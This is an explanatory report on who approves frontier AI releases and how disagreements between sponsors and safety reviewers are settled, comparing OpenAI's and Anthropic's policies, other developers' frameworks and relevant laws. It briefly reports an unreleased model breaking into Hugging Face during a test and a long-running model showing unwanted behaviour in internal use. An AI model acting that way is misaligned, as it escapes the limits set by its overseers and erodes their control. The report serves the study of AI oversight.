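# Escalation and tie-break rules in AI release and deployment sign-off

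## What is a release sign-off, and why ask two parties?

A release sign-off is the recorded approval that an artificial intelligence (AI) model needs before its developer moves it to the next stage of use. Companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier models, ask for this approval because a new model may be capable of serious harm, such as finding security flaws in software. Tests before launch also reveal only part of what the model can do. One team usually proposes the release, and one or more other people judge whether the model is safe enough. If they disagree, the company's rules for settling the disagreement determine how much the safety judgment counts.

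Most of these rules are in safety policies that the companies write for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve such policies. Nine set conditions for halting a planned deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Someone still has to judge whether a particular model meets those conditions.

### From training to release

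OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the life of the company's models into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model inside sandboxes, computing environments with restricted access to outside systems. In internal deployment, the company lets its own staff and systems use the model for real work. In external deployment, also called release, it makes the model available to people outside the company. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, so a model that goes through all three needs at least two approvals.

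Approval may be needed even earlier, while the model is still in training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. According to *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), risks now emerge during development itself, which is a reason to look this early.

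Once a model is deployed internally, it often has more access than any version the public will see. OpenAI's employees can connect an internal model to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal research system may be able to run code on company servers, which an external chatbot cannot do.

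Approval at this stage has nonetheless been the weaker of the two. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) concluded in April 2025 that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. Three companies' answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, were uneven:

- xAI reported no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment.
- Zhipu AI reported formal requirements, but less stringent ones than for external deployment.
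- OpenAI pointed to its rule that models at or approaching its highest capability level, "Critical", need additional safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release them.

These are the companies' own accounts from mid-2025. OpenAI, at least, has since tightened its practice and now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

A model can also lose its approval. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It therefore had to decide twice whether the model was safe enough for internal use, with better evidence the second time.

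Approval for external deployment comes last, and it can require new safeguards, as it did for OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that the model had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, with suitable tools and access, it could find unreported security flaws and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems without a human directing every stage. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating, which required the company to add stronger safeguards before launch. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, OpenAI planned to start with a limited group of users, and Amelia Glaese, one of its vice presidents, acknowledged that the extra measures might sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. OpenAI later held back another model, GPT‑6.1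 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### Who proposes a release, and what the reviewers see

The sponsor is the team or executive that proposes the release and gains if it goes ahead. It submits its case for approval to a reviewer, a person or body that judges whether the release is safe enough. At OpenAI the main reviewing body is the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. In April 2025 OpenAI explained that the group reads two reports, one of which describes the model's safeguards and the evidence that they work. The group then assesses the residual risk, the risk that remains with those safeguards in place, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

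Test results seldom settle the question on their own. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI first runs tests with warning levels set in advance. These tests can help rule out a dangerous ability if the model scores low, but a high score does not prove that the model has it. OpenAI therefore also uses red-teaming (deliberate attempts by experts to make the model misbehave), outside consultations and, in some cases, costly tests by third parties. It treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools and techniques may draw out more later. The final determination is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If OpenAI accepts the risk, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold.

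Two careful people could read that file and reach different answers. One might find an ambiguous test result reassuring, while the other sees it as a reason to test again.

Some reviewers now come from outside the company. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators in November 2026. Depending on the evaluation, they may receive model checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, and may talk with the staff responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This access lets an evaluator look for problems that the company did not think to test for, but it does not by itself give the evaluator any say over the release.

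### Four powers that go by the name of review

"Review" can mean anything from receiving a copy of a report to stopping a launch. For example, OpenAI wrote in its 2026 post that its determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open what happens if the group disagrees. Four powers need to be distinguished: being informed, advising, making a binding objection, and deciding.

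A person with the power to be informed receives the evidence and the decision. An adviser also gives an opinion, which the decision-maker may reject. A binding objection, or veto, stops the release unless the reviewer who made it withdraws it. The decision-maker can choose to release the model or hold it, while a reviewer with a veto can only block its release.

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, published as a beta (OpenAI, 2023), was unusually explicit about most of these roles. The board of directors was to receive documentation without having to ask for it. The Safety Advisory Group assessed each case and proposed next steps. The chief executive, or a designee, made the final decision and could do so without the group's participation; the document specified that the group had no ability to "filibuster". The board could reverse the decision afterwards. Nobody held a binding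 objection, and the advisory group, despite its expertise and formal place in the process, could only advise. OpenAI's later *Preparedness Framework* likewise lets leadership approve or reject the group's recommendations.

We can tell the powers apart by asking what happens if the reviewer says no and won't reconsider. If someone else can still approve the release, the reviewer, whatever their job title, is an adviser.

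### Why ask a second party

Under two-party review, a release needs approval from two parties, and either can block it. The rule takes time to follow and will sometimes delay a model that was already safe. There are two reasons to use it anyway.

One reason to ask two parties is that the second may catch a mistake the first missed. OpenAI's long-running model went into internal use because the existing tests did not cover the way it would fail, and someone asking different questions might have noticed the gap. How much protection a second party adds depends on how often each one errs and whether they tend to make the same errors. Two reviewers who read the same summary of the same tests will both miss whatever it leaves out.

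The other reason to ask two parties is that the sponsor gains from a release, perhaps in revenue or in seeing years of work reach users, and this can bias even an honest person's reading of doubtful evidence. A second party without that stake has less reason to read it generously. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, another AI developer, shares this concern and wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The blogger thezvi quotes his essay at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleged that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reported. A court has yet to test that allegation. Despite such concerns, the companies that build the models still do much of the testing internally, as Kumari pointed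 out in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

The argument from interest fails if one party controls the other. Suppose the sponsor sets the reviewer's pay, approves the reviewer's budget and can close the reviewer's team. The reviewer now has something to lose by objecting and nothing to lose by approving. That gives the reviewer the same interest in the result as the sponsor, so the second signature no longer adds a separate point of view. The argument from error still partly holds, since a subordinate can spot a faulty calculation but may not press the point.

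Even if a sponsor doesn't directly control the reviewer, both may answer to the same executive. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the company's leadership appointed the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, in consultation with the board, and also made the final decision. Companies can also reorganise their internal reviewers. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains, so the episode doesn't prove that a company removed an inconvenient reviewer, but it does show why outsiders ask who has the power to do so.

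Bringing in outsiders reduces this control but doesn't remove it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and that both sides agree on clear ways to escalate concerns. The first agreements are narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces the terms published by Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four evaluators. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so.

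### What can happen when two parties vote

In a hypothetical company, three people have a role in a release. The sponsor runs the product team and wants to launch a new model. The safety reviewer has studied the evidence and must approve or object. The chief executive takes no part in the initial review but settles any disagreement. There are four possible combinations of the sponsor's and the safety reviewer's answers.

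| Sponsor | Safety reviewer | Position | Tie-break rule needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Agreement to release | No |
| Approves | Objects | Split | Yes |
| Objects | Approves | Split | Yes |
| Objects | Objects | Agreement to hold | No |

A split is a review in which one party approves and the other objects. Usually the sponsor approves and the reviewer objects, but the reverse can happen, for instance if the sponsor's engineers find a late fault that the reviewer considers harmless. A tie-break rule turns a split into a decision. It is needed only for splits, because when the parties agree, their shared answer is the decision.

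The simplest tie-break rule is that any objection wins. The safety reviewer's objection is then binding, and the model can't be released until the reviewer is satisfied. Many organisations prefer escalation, in which a person or body with higher authority, called the arbiter, decides the split. Here the arbiter is the chief executive. If the chief executive releases the model while the safety reviewer still objects, that is an override. A company could instead give the chief executive a one-way override, which allows them to stop a model the reviewers approved but not to approve one the reviewers stopped.

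The rules also need to set the default outcome, which is what happens to the model while the two parties disagree. For a model that has not yet launched, the natural default is to wait. The choice is harder when the reviewer objects after staff have begun using the model, because doing nothing then lets the use continue. OpenAI chose to pause its long-running model while it investigated.

Any of these rules can lead a company to release an unsafe model (a wrongful release) or hold back a safe one (a wrongful hold). A wrongful hold harms the company and the people who would have benefited from the model.

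### Decisions a company can take back

The harm from a wrongful release depends heavily on whether the company can undo it. With hosted access, the model runs on the company's own computers and users send requests to it, so the company can restrict or withdraw the service. If the company instead publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, anyone who downloads them can keep and run a copy that the company cannot take back.

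OpenAI (2024) described its experience of both in a comment to a US government agency. In 2019 it was unsure whether people would misuse its language model GPT‑2, for example to write phishing emails, so it released a family of versions gradually and published the full weights only after it had seen no significant misuse. For the more capable GPT‑3, in 2020, it chose hosted access, partly because selling the product helped to pay for research. OpenAI also argued that hosting was safer, because it could not adjust access to an openly released model that turned out to have harmful uses. It later worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who abused one of its hosted models.

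A company can withdraw hosted access to a model to prevent further use, but this does not repair damage that users or the model have already done. The speed of withdrawal therefore matters. IT之家 reported that OpenAI has built a system that can halt further model output in its research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command. A decision to hold a release is easier to reverse because the company can still release the model later, although it cannot recover the lost time.

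If the chief executive in the example sides with the sponsor and the safety reviewer later proves right, the company can withdraw a hosted model and limit the harm. Once it has published the weights, though, it can no longer keep the model out of anyone's hands.

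## What do published rules say happens when reviewers disagree?

Under OpenAI's written rules, the chief executive decides when a sponsor wants to release a model and a safety reviewer objects. Anthropic names two people who decide together but gives no rule for when they disagree. Other large developers have named a senior person or body that approves a model, but have said little about disagreement within that body. Laws in California and Europe require companies to describe or organise their decision-making but leave the tie-break rule to them.

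### OpenAI: the chief executive decides

Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out who decides. Version 2, last updated on 15 April 2025, covers only risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. As in the 2023 framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk and whether to deploy.

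OpenAI's chief executive can launch a model even if the group recommends stronger safeguards. OpenAI kept its earlier rule that the group cannot "filibuster", so the group can't block a release by objecting or delaying.

When members of the group disagree, its chair makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI sets no voting rule and doesn't require the chair to report a minority's view. If most members thought the safeguards inadequate, the chair could still recommend deployment in the group's name, and the chief executive might not learn how the members were split.

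Leadership still appoints the chair and members, but Appendix B drops the 2023 framework's requirement that it consult the board. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate.

After reading the report on a model's safeguards, the group has three options:

- It can recommend deployment, if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.
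- It can ask for further tests of the safeguards.
- It can find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones, or different conditions for deployment.

The list does not include an outright recommendation against release, although a finding that the safeguards are insufficient comes close. OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

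One part of the framework could suggest that the group has more power than this. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability, the level below Critical, until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and it makes the group responsible for assessing whether it has done so. An unfavourable finding might therefore block the release. Appendix B suggests otherwise, since leadership may accept residual risks and makes the final decision on all of the group's recommendations. A chief executive who overrode the finding would still have to maintain that the risk was low enough after the group responsible for assessing it had concluded that it wasn't.

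People outside the company might never learn of such an override. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing its reasons for the decision, but not the group's recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information.

### What the Safety Advisory Group controls

The group does make the final decision on whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. It also approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm. When automated tests leave doubt about a model's abilities, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts.

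These powers affect which models the group examines and which dangers it looks for. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and major changes to existing models, such as publishing their weights. It also covers AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them, so Appendix B applies to some internal deployments. But the group's control over the evidence does not extend to the release decision, which leadership could make before a deep dive had finished.

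OpenAI doesn't set a default outcome for the period when leadership and the group disagree. An unreleased model stays unreleased only because nobody has approved it yet. Under the fast track in Appendix B, the group urgently handles reports of rapidly developing risks, and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. OpenAI does not have to suspend a model already in use during these discussions.

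OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) sets a firmer default, under which the company will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. OpenAI has also treated some models as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule out that they had. Both rules cover uncertainty about a model, but neither specifies whose assessment counts when two people have reached firm, conflicting conclusions. OpenAI refers readers back to Appendix B for details of its deployment governance, and its announcement of the newer document described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

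### The board and its safety committee

Under Appendix B, OpenAI's board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course. As worded, this power would let the board stop a model that the chief executive had approved or release one that the chief executive had held back. The board's Safety and Security Committee can observe the process, review decisions and require reports.

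Leadership does not need the board's approval before a launch, so a reversal by the board comes too late if the company has already published the model's weights.

The committee can also delay or halt a release, a power that Appendix B does not mention. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns. A year later OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. Under the statement of no objection issued by Delaware's attorney general, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds, but it cannot use this power to force a release.

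The restructuring also requires the new corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they make safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, considers this duty the most important of the 20 concessions it counts that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI. Two directors could both respect the duty and still disagree about a model.

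OpenAI wrote Appendix B before its restructuring and mentions only the "OpenAI Board of Directors", so it is now less clear which board the term refers to. There are now two main boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for the corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. In November 2026 OpenAI described the safety committee as part of the Foundation's board. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, according to the Foundation's announcement that Paul Christiano had joined its board. A third board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees the most serious risks for the purposes of European rules, but OpenAI does not state whether this board can stop a launch.

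### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

OpenAI has said that it will replace the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from December 2023. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company had concluded the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. The rewrite was prompted by an unreleased OpenAI model breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and by signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, names the same two developments.

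OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version. On 28 September it was still working on a framework to codify its safety documentation for training runs.

In version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no models with Critical capabilities and expected to update the framework before it reached that level. It also committed to halt further development of any such model until it had specified the safeguards and security controls the model would need. But on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical under the existing framework and described the stronger safeguards in a post. As far as its public documents show, OpenAI worked out the safeguards for a Critical model before it updated the rules on who approves them.

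OpenAI's account of 18 November makes the advisory group's role less clear. Version 2 requires the group to review the reports on every covered deployment, but OpenAI now writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The account covers every move between research, internal use and release, so "may" could allow for many smaller approvals that the framework never covered, or it could mean that the group's review has become optional.

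OpenAI can change its rules on disagreement through the same process it uses to decide on a release. The advisory group reviews the proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. The chief executive therefore resolves disagreements and can also change the rule for resolving them, unless the board intervenes.

### Anthropic: two people decide, with no tie-break

Anthropic organises its approvals around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, each report describes the dangers of Anthropic's models and the safeguards against them, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. Internal experts write the draft, other staff look for weaknesses in it, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments.

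The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for implementing the policy. Together they make the "ultimate determination" about whether the risk assessment is adequate and about any resulting plans for deployment or development.

The policy has no rule for cases where the chief executive finds the assessment adequate and the officer does not. No such rule appears in its sections on procedure and governance or in its appendices, and the change log, which runs from September 2023 to July 2026, does not record one being added or removed.

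On one reading, the chief executive and the officer must both approve, which makes this a two-party review in which either can block the model. The policy assigns the determination to the chief executive *and* the officer, and it lists "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions" among the officer's duties, which would mean little if the decision could go ahead without that approval. Elsewhere, Anthropic states explicitly when one opinion is enough. For example, a Risk Report counts as "significantly redacted" if the officer, the chief executive, the board *or* the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that it is.

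Alternatively, the chief executive may prevail. The officer is an employee, and the policy does not specify who appoints or can remove the officer, or whom they report to. A chief executive normally has authority over staff unless a rule limits it, and nothing in the policy clearly does. The company may have written "ultimate determination" simply expecting the two to agree.

The officer can also make judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the policy, which could matter if the officer and the chief executive disagree. An officer might use this power to rule that both approvals are necessary. The chief executive could reply that the power was never meant to let officers define their own authority, and the policy provides no way to settle that dispute.

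The wording favours the reading that both the chief executive and the officer must approve. But it gives little protection to an officer who uses that veto, because the chief executive may be able to replace them. Unlike OpenAI's chief executive, Anthropic's needs the approval of the board, which consults the Trust, to change the policy, and so cannot unilaterally remove the officer's role from it.

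### Releases between Risk Reports

A Risk Report covers models that are already public on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication, and some models in internal use. It is therefore not a release sign-off in the usual sense, and Anthropic does not publish one with every new model.

Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis of a newly released model if it is significantly more capable than the models whose risks the company has already analysed in public. It does the same for an internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions in a high-stakes setting. For an internal model, the company has 30 days from when it determines that the model poses those risks, so staff may already be using the model when the analysis appears.

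The policy does not state whether the chief executive and the officer must jointly approve these separate analyses. Deployment decisions still need the officer's approval under a general clause that does not mention the chief executive. Read alone, that clause would give the officer a veto over individual releases. Anthropic's next Risk Report must explain how the company decided on internal deployments between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable given anything it has learned since.

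### When Anthropic's board and Trust must approve

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The board and the Trust usually learn of a decision only after the chief executive and the officer have approved a Risk Report. They then receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback, so they can see staff criticism even if the two decision-makers rejected it.

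Anthropic's board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to move forward. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a company's own models add relatively little risk, given the dangers that other developers' models already create.

This argument warrants extra care because every developer can make it at the same time, and it becomes easier to make as competitors grow more reckless. A company could come to accept a risk it would once have refused, even though its own safeguards had not improved.

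Anthropic's policy requires both the board and the Trust to approve the report. If the board approves it but the Trust refuses, the model is held back.

If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk to be high and bases its decision *partly* on marginal risk, its policy requires it to add an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public. The board and the Trust become involved only if marginal risk plays a *major* role. The policy doesn't name who decides whether the role is major, but the officer is a likely candidate because they have the power to interpret the policy. The people whose decision would be escalated may therefore influence whether it is escalated.

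OpenAI's rules allow it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The chief executive can make this decision without the board's prior approval.

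The Trust's other powers under the policy mainly concern information. In version 3.2, from April 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave it regular briefings and the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The policy does not give the Trust or the board the power to reverse an ordinary deployment decision. A company's board can usually overrule its chief executive anyway, but Anthropic has not explained how this would work for a model release.

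Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It makes a similar commitment for when all relevant competitors can show strong safety measures. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic does not specify in these commitments who decides whether the safety argument is strong enough.

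The table compares the two companies' rules. "Not stated" means that the company's policy has no rule on the point.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic: ordinary Risk Report | Anthropic: marginal risk plays a major role |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who advises?** | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts and, usually, trusted outsiders | The same people |
| **Who decides?** | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust must also approve |
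| **Who appoints the reviewers?** | Chief executive or designee | Not stated | Not stated |
| **Who can reverse the decision?** | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | Not stated | Not stated |
| **What happens on a split?** | Chief executive or designee decides | Not stated | Either the board or the Trust can block |
| **What is the default outcome?** | Not stated | Not stated | The model waits, by implication |

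### Five other developers

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI published safety frameworks in 2025. These show how each company initially assigned the sign-off decision, but companies revise such documents often, so the 2025 editions may not match current practice.

In the February 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind set capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks. A model that reaches one of these levels can be generally released only after the appropriate governance body finds its safety case adequate. The company listed several internal councils that might review its response to a dangerous capability, but did not rank their authority.

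**Microsoft's** *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates. They receive the test results and a recommendation, which must include an argument that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, research or product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines where needed. A leadership team can then ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the model.

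**Amazon.** Under Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, the evaluation team reports any model that exceeds a danger threshold to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president in charge of the team developing the model. Senior leadership must approve the safeguards before deployment. The senior vice president probably sponsors the release or manages its sponsor, and so has a stake in the result.

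**xAI.** The company's *Risk Management Framework* assigns responsibility for particular risks to "risk owners". It is less specific about who approves a release.

At Microsoft and Meta, much as at OpenAI, specialists advise and senior leaders decide, so a disagreement between a sponsor and a safety reviewer goes to the leaders. None of the five frameworks appears to include a rule for when the leaders disagree. This matters most at Amazon, where the people who receive the warning have different jobs and could easily disagree about it.

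### What the laws and the White House accord require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure the developer follows this process. The law doesn't specify who makes the decision, and it doesn't require a second approver or a tie-break rule.

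A developer can still break the law by ignoring its own published rules. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this requirement, and the framework includes a commitment not to deploy a model whose risk exceeds acceptable levels. If the company judged a model's risk unacceptable and released it anyway, the violation would be fairly clear. A violation would be much harder to show if the Safety Advisory Group judged the risk unacceptable and the chief executive disagreed, because Appendix B makes the chief executive's judgment the company's. Anthropic handles the law's specific definitions in separate compliance documents, so its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is not a complete guide to its legal commitments.

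New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on safety frameworks that developers write and publish themselves.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further into how a company organises the decision. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its most serious risks are acceptable. They also agree to divide responsibility for those risks:

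- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages them.
- The executives who run activities such as research and product development manage the risks that their own work creates.
- At least one other executive supports and monitors that work, and cannot also run the activities that create the risks.

The code thus gives a senior reviewer some independence from the sponsor, but it does not make that reviewer's objection binding. If the head of product considered a risk acceptable and the monitoring executive did not, the company would still need its own rule to resolve the disagreement.

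OpenAI and five other technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). ITPro reported that OpenAI said it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the accord. An assessor who found that a company's controls had failed could report this to the board committee, but nothing in the reported terms would let the assessor hold a release.

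## Which tie-break rule should settle a split?

The law leaves each company to choose its own tie-break rule. The choice depends mainly on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to hold back a safe one. If it would be far worse, a single objection should stop the release. If the two mistakes are closer in severity, it is usually better to let a third reviewer decide. A company can often do better still by holding the model until someone has run a named test, but only if the reviewers disagree about something a test can measure.

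### How often each rule leads to a mistake

Suppose two reviewers at a company judge every model independently. Each passes an unsafe model 20% of the time and objects to a safe one 10% of the time.

If both reviewers must approve, the company releases an unsafe model only when both miss the danger, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. It releases a safe model only when neither objects, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so it wrongly holds back the other 19% of safe models.

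If one reviewer's approval is enough to release a model, the company stops an unsafe model only when both reviewers catch the danger. That happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so the company releases the other 36% of unsafe models. It holds back a safe model only when both reviewers object, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

A third reviewer, as accurate as the first two and independent of them, could instead decide the splits. The first two split over 32% of unsafe models (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) and 18% of safe ones (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The third passes a fifth of the disputed unsafe models, which adds 6.4 percentage points to the 4% that both reviewers passed, so 10.4% of unsafe models pass. The third also objects to a tenth of the disputed safe models, which adds 1.8 points to the 1% that both stopped, so the company wrongly holds 2.8% of safe models.

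The company might let a chair decide. If the chair is one of the two reviewers, the result always matches the chair's own view, so the error rates are those of one person, 20% and 10%. The other reviewer can affect the result only by persuading the chair. A chair from outside the pair who studies the evidence afresh is a third reviewer.

Under the last rule, a split holds the model until someone runs a named test, and the model is released only if it passes. Suppose the test passes 5% of unsafe models and fails 5% of safe ones, independently of the reviewers' mistakes. Wrongful releases come to 4% + (32% × 0.05) = 5.6%, and wrongful holds to 1% + (18% × 0.05) = 1.9%. But the 18% of safe models that split the reviewers have to wait for the test.

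| Tie-break rule | Wrongful release (share of unsafe models) | Wrongful hold (share of safe models) |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 4% | 19% |
| Either approval suffices | 36% | 1% |
| Third reviewer decides | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Chair, one of the two, decides | 20% | 10% |
| Hold until a named test is done | 5.6% | 1.9%, plus delays |

No tie-break rule can correct a mistake that both reviewers make, because the rule applies only when they disagree. Even if a perfect test settled every split, 4% of unsafe models would be released and 1% of safe ones held. The figures assume that both reviewers judge the evidence, unlike a sponsor who always approves, and that they don't tend to miss the same things.

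### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz developed the theory behind this comparison. Their 1986 paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, contrasts two ways to organise decisions among people who make mistakes. A project goes ahead in a hierarchy only if each level approves it in turn, while any one member of a polyarchy can accept it. With two people, a hierarchy has the same error rates as the rule "both must approve", and a polyarchy has the same error rates as "either approval suffices".

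Every member of a committee evaluates every project, whereas the upper level of a hierarchy sees only what the lower level has approved (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*). A hierarchy therefore saves work. If 5% of models are unsafe, the first reviewer in the example stops 13.5% of all models, and the second never reviews them. But the company never learns whether the second reviewer would have disagreed about those models. A company that wants to know how often its reviewers split should have both review every model.

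The 1988 paper also covers how many approvals a committee should require. A majority is best if reviewers are equally prone to both kinds of mistake and a project picked at random would, on average, break even. The rule should be stricter if bad projects are more common or do more damage. Sah and Stiglitz found that a larger committee should require more approvals, but the number should rise more slowly than the committee's size.

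More reviewers can help a great deal. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) argues that enough decision-makers, suitably arranged, could decide perfectly even if each was quite fallible, as long as their judgments were better than random. But a frontier developer has few people who can judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and each extra review takes up some of their time.

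### When should one objection hold a release?

Let D be the cost of delaying a safe model and H the harm from releasing an unsafe one. If the probability that the model is unsafe is p, releasing it has an expected cost of p × H, and holding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. The company should hold the model when the first figure is larger, which is the case when

p > D / (D + H).

If H is 9 times D, the company should hold any model with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. If H is 99 times D, the threshold falls to 1%.

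To apply this to a split, we need to know how likely a disputed model is to be unsafe. If 50 of 1,000 models are unsafe, a model has a 5% chance of being unsafe before any review. The two reviewers would split over 16 of the 50 unsafe models (32%) and 171 of the 950 safe ones (18%), so 16 of the 187 disputed models, or about 8.6%, would be unsafe. One approval and one objection therefore raise the probability that a model is unsafe from 5% to about 8.6%, because an objection from these reviewers is stronger evidence than an approval.

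If the chance that the model is unsafe is 8.6%, the company should hold it when H is 99 times D and release it when H is 9 times D. The two options are equally good when H is about 10.7 times D. The company should require both approvals above that ratio and accept one below it, unless harm from an unsafe release is so small that the company needn't review the model at all. Even two approvals leave a 0.26% chance that the model is unsafe, which is too high if H is more than about 385 times D. In that case, the company needs better evidence before it releases anything.

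The next table shows the average cost of mistakes per model under each rule, as a multiple of D. The figures for the named test are based on an assumed waiting cost of a tenth of D. They leave out what the company pays the reviewers and testers.

| Tie-break rule | If H is 9 times D | If H is 99 times D |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Either approval suffices | 0.17 | 1.79 |
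| Third reviewer decides | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Chair, one of the two, decides | 0.19 | 1.09 |
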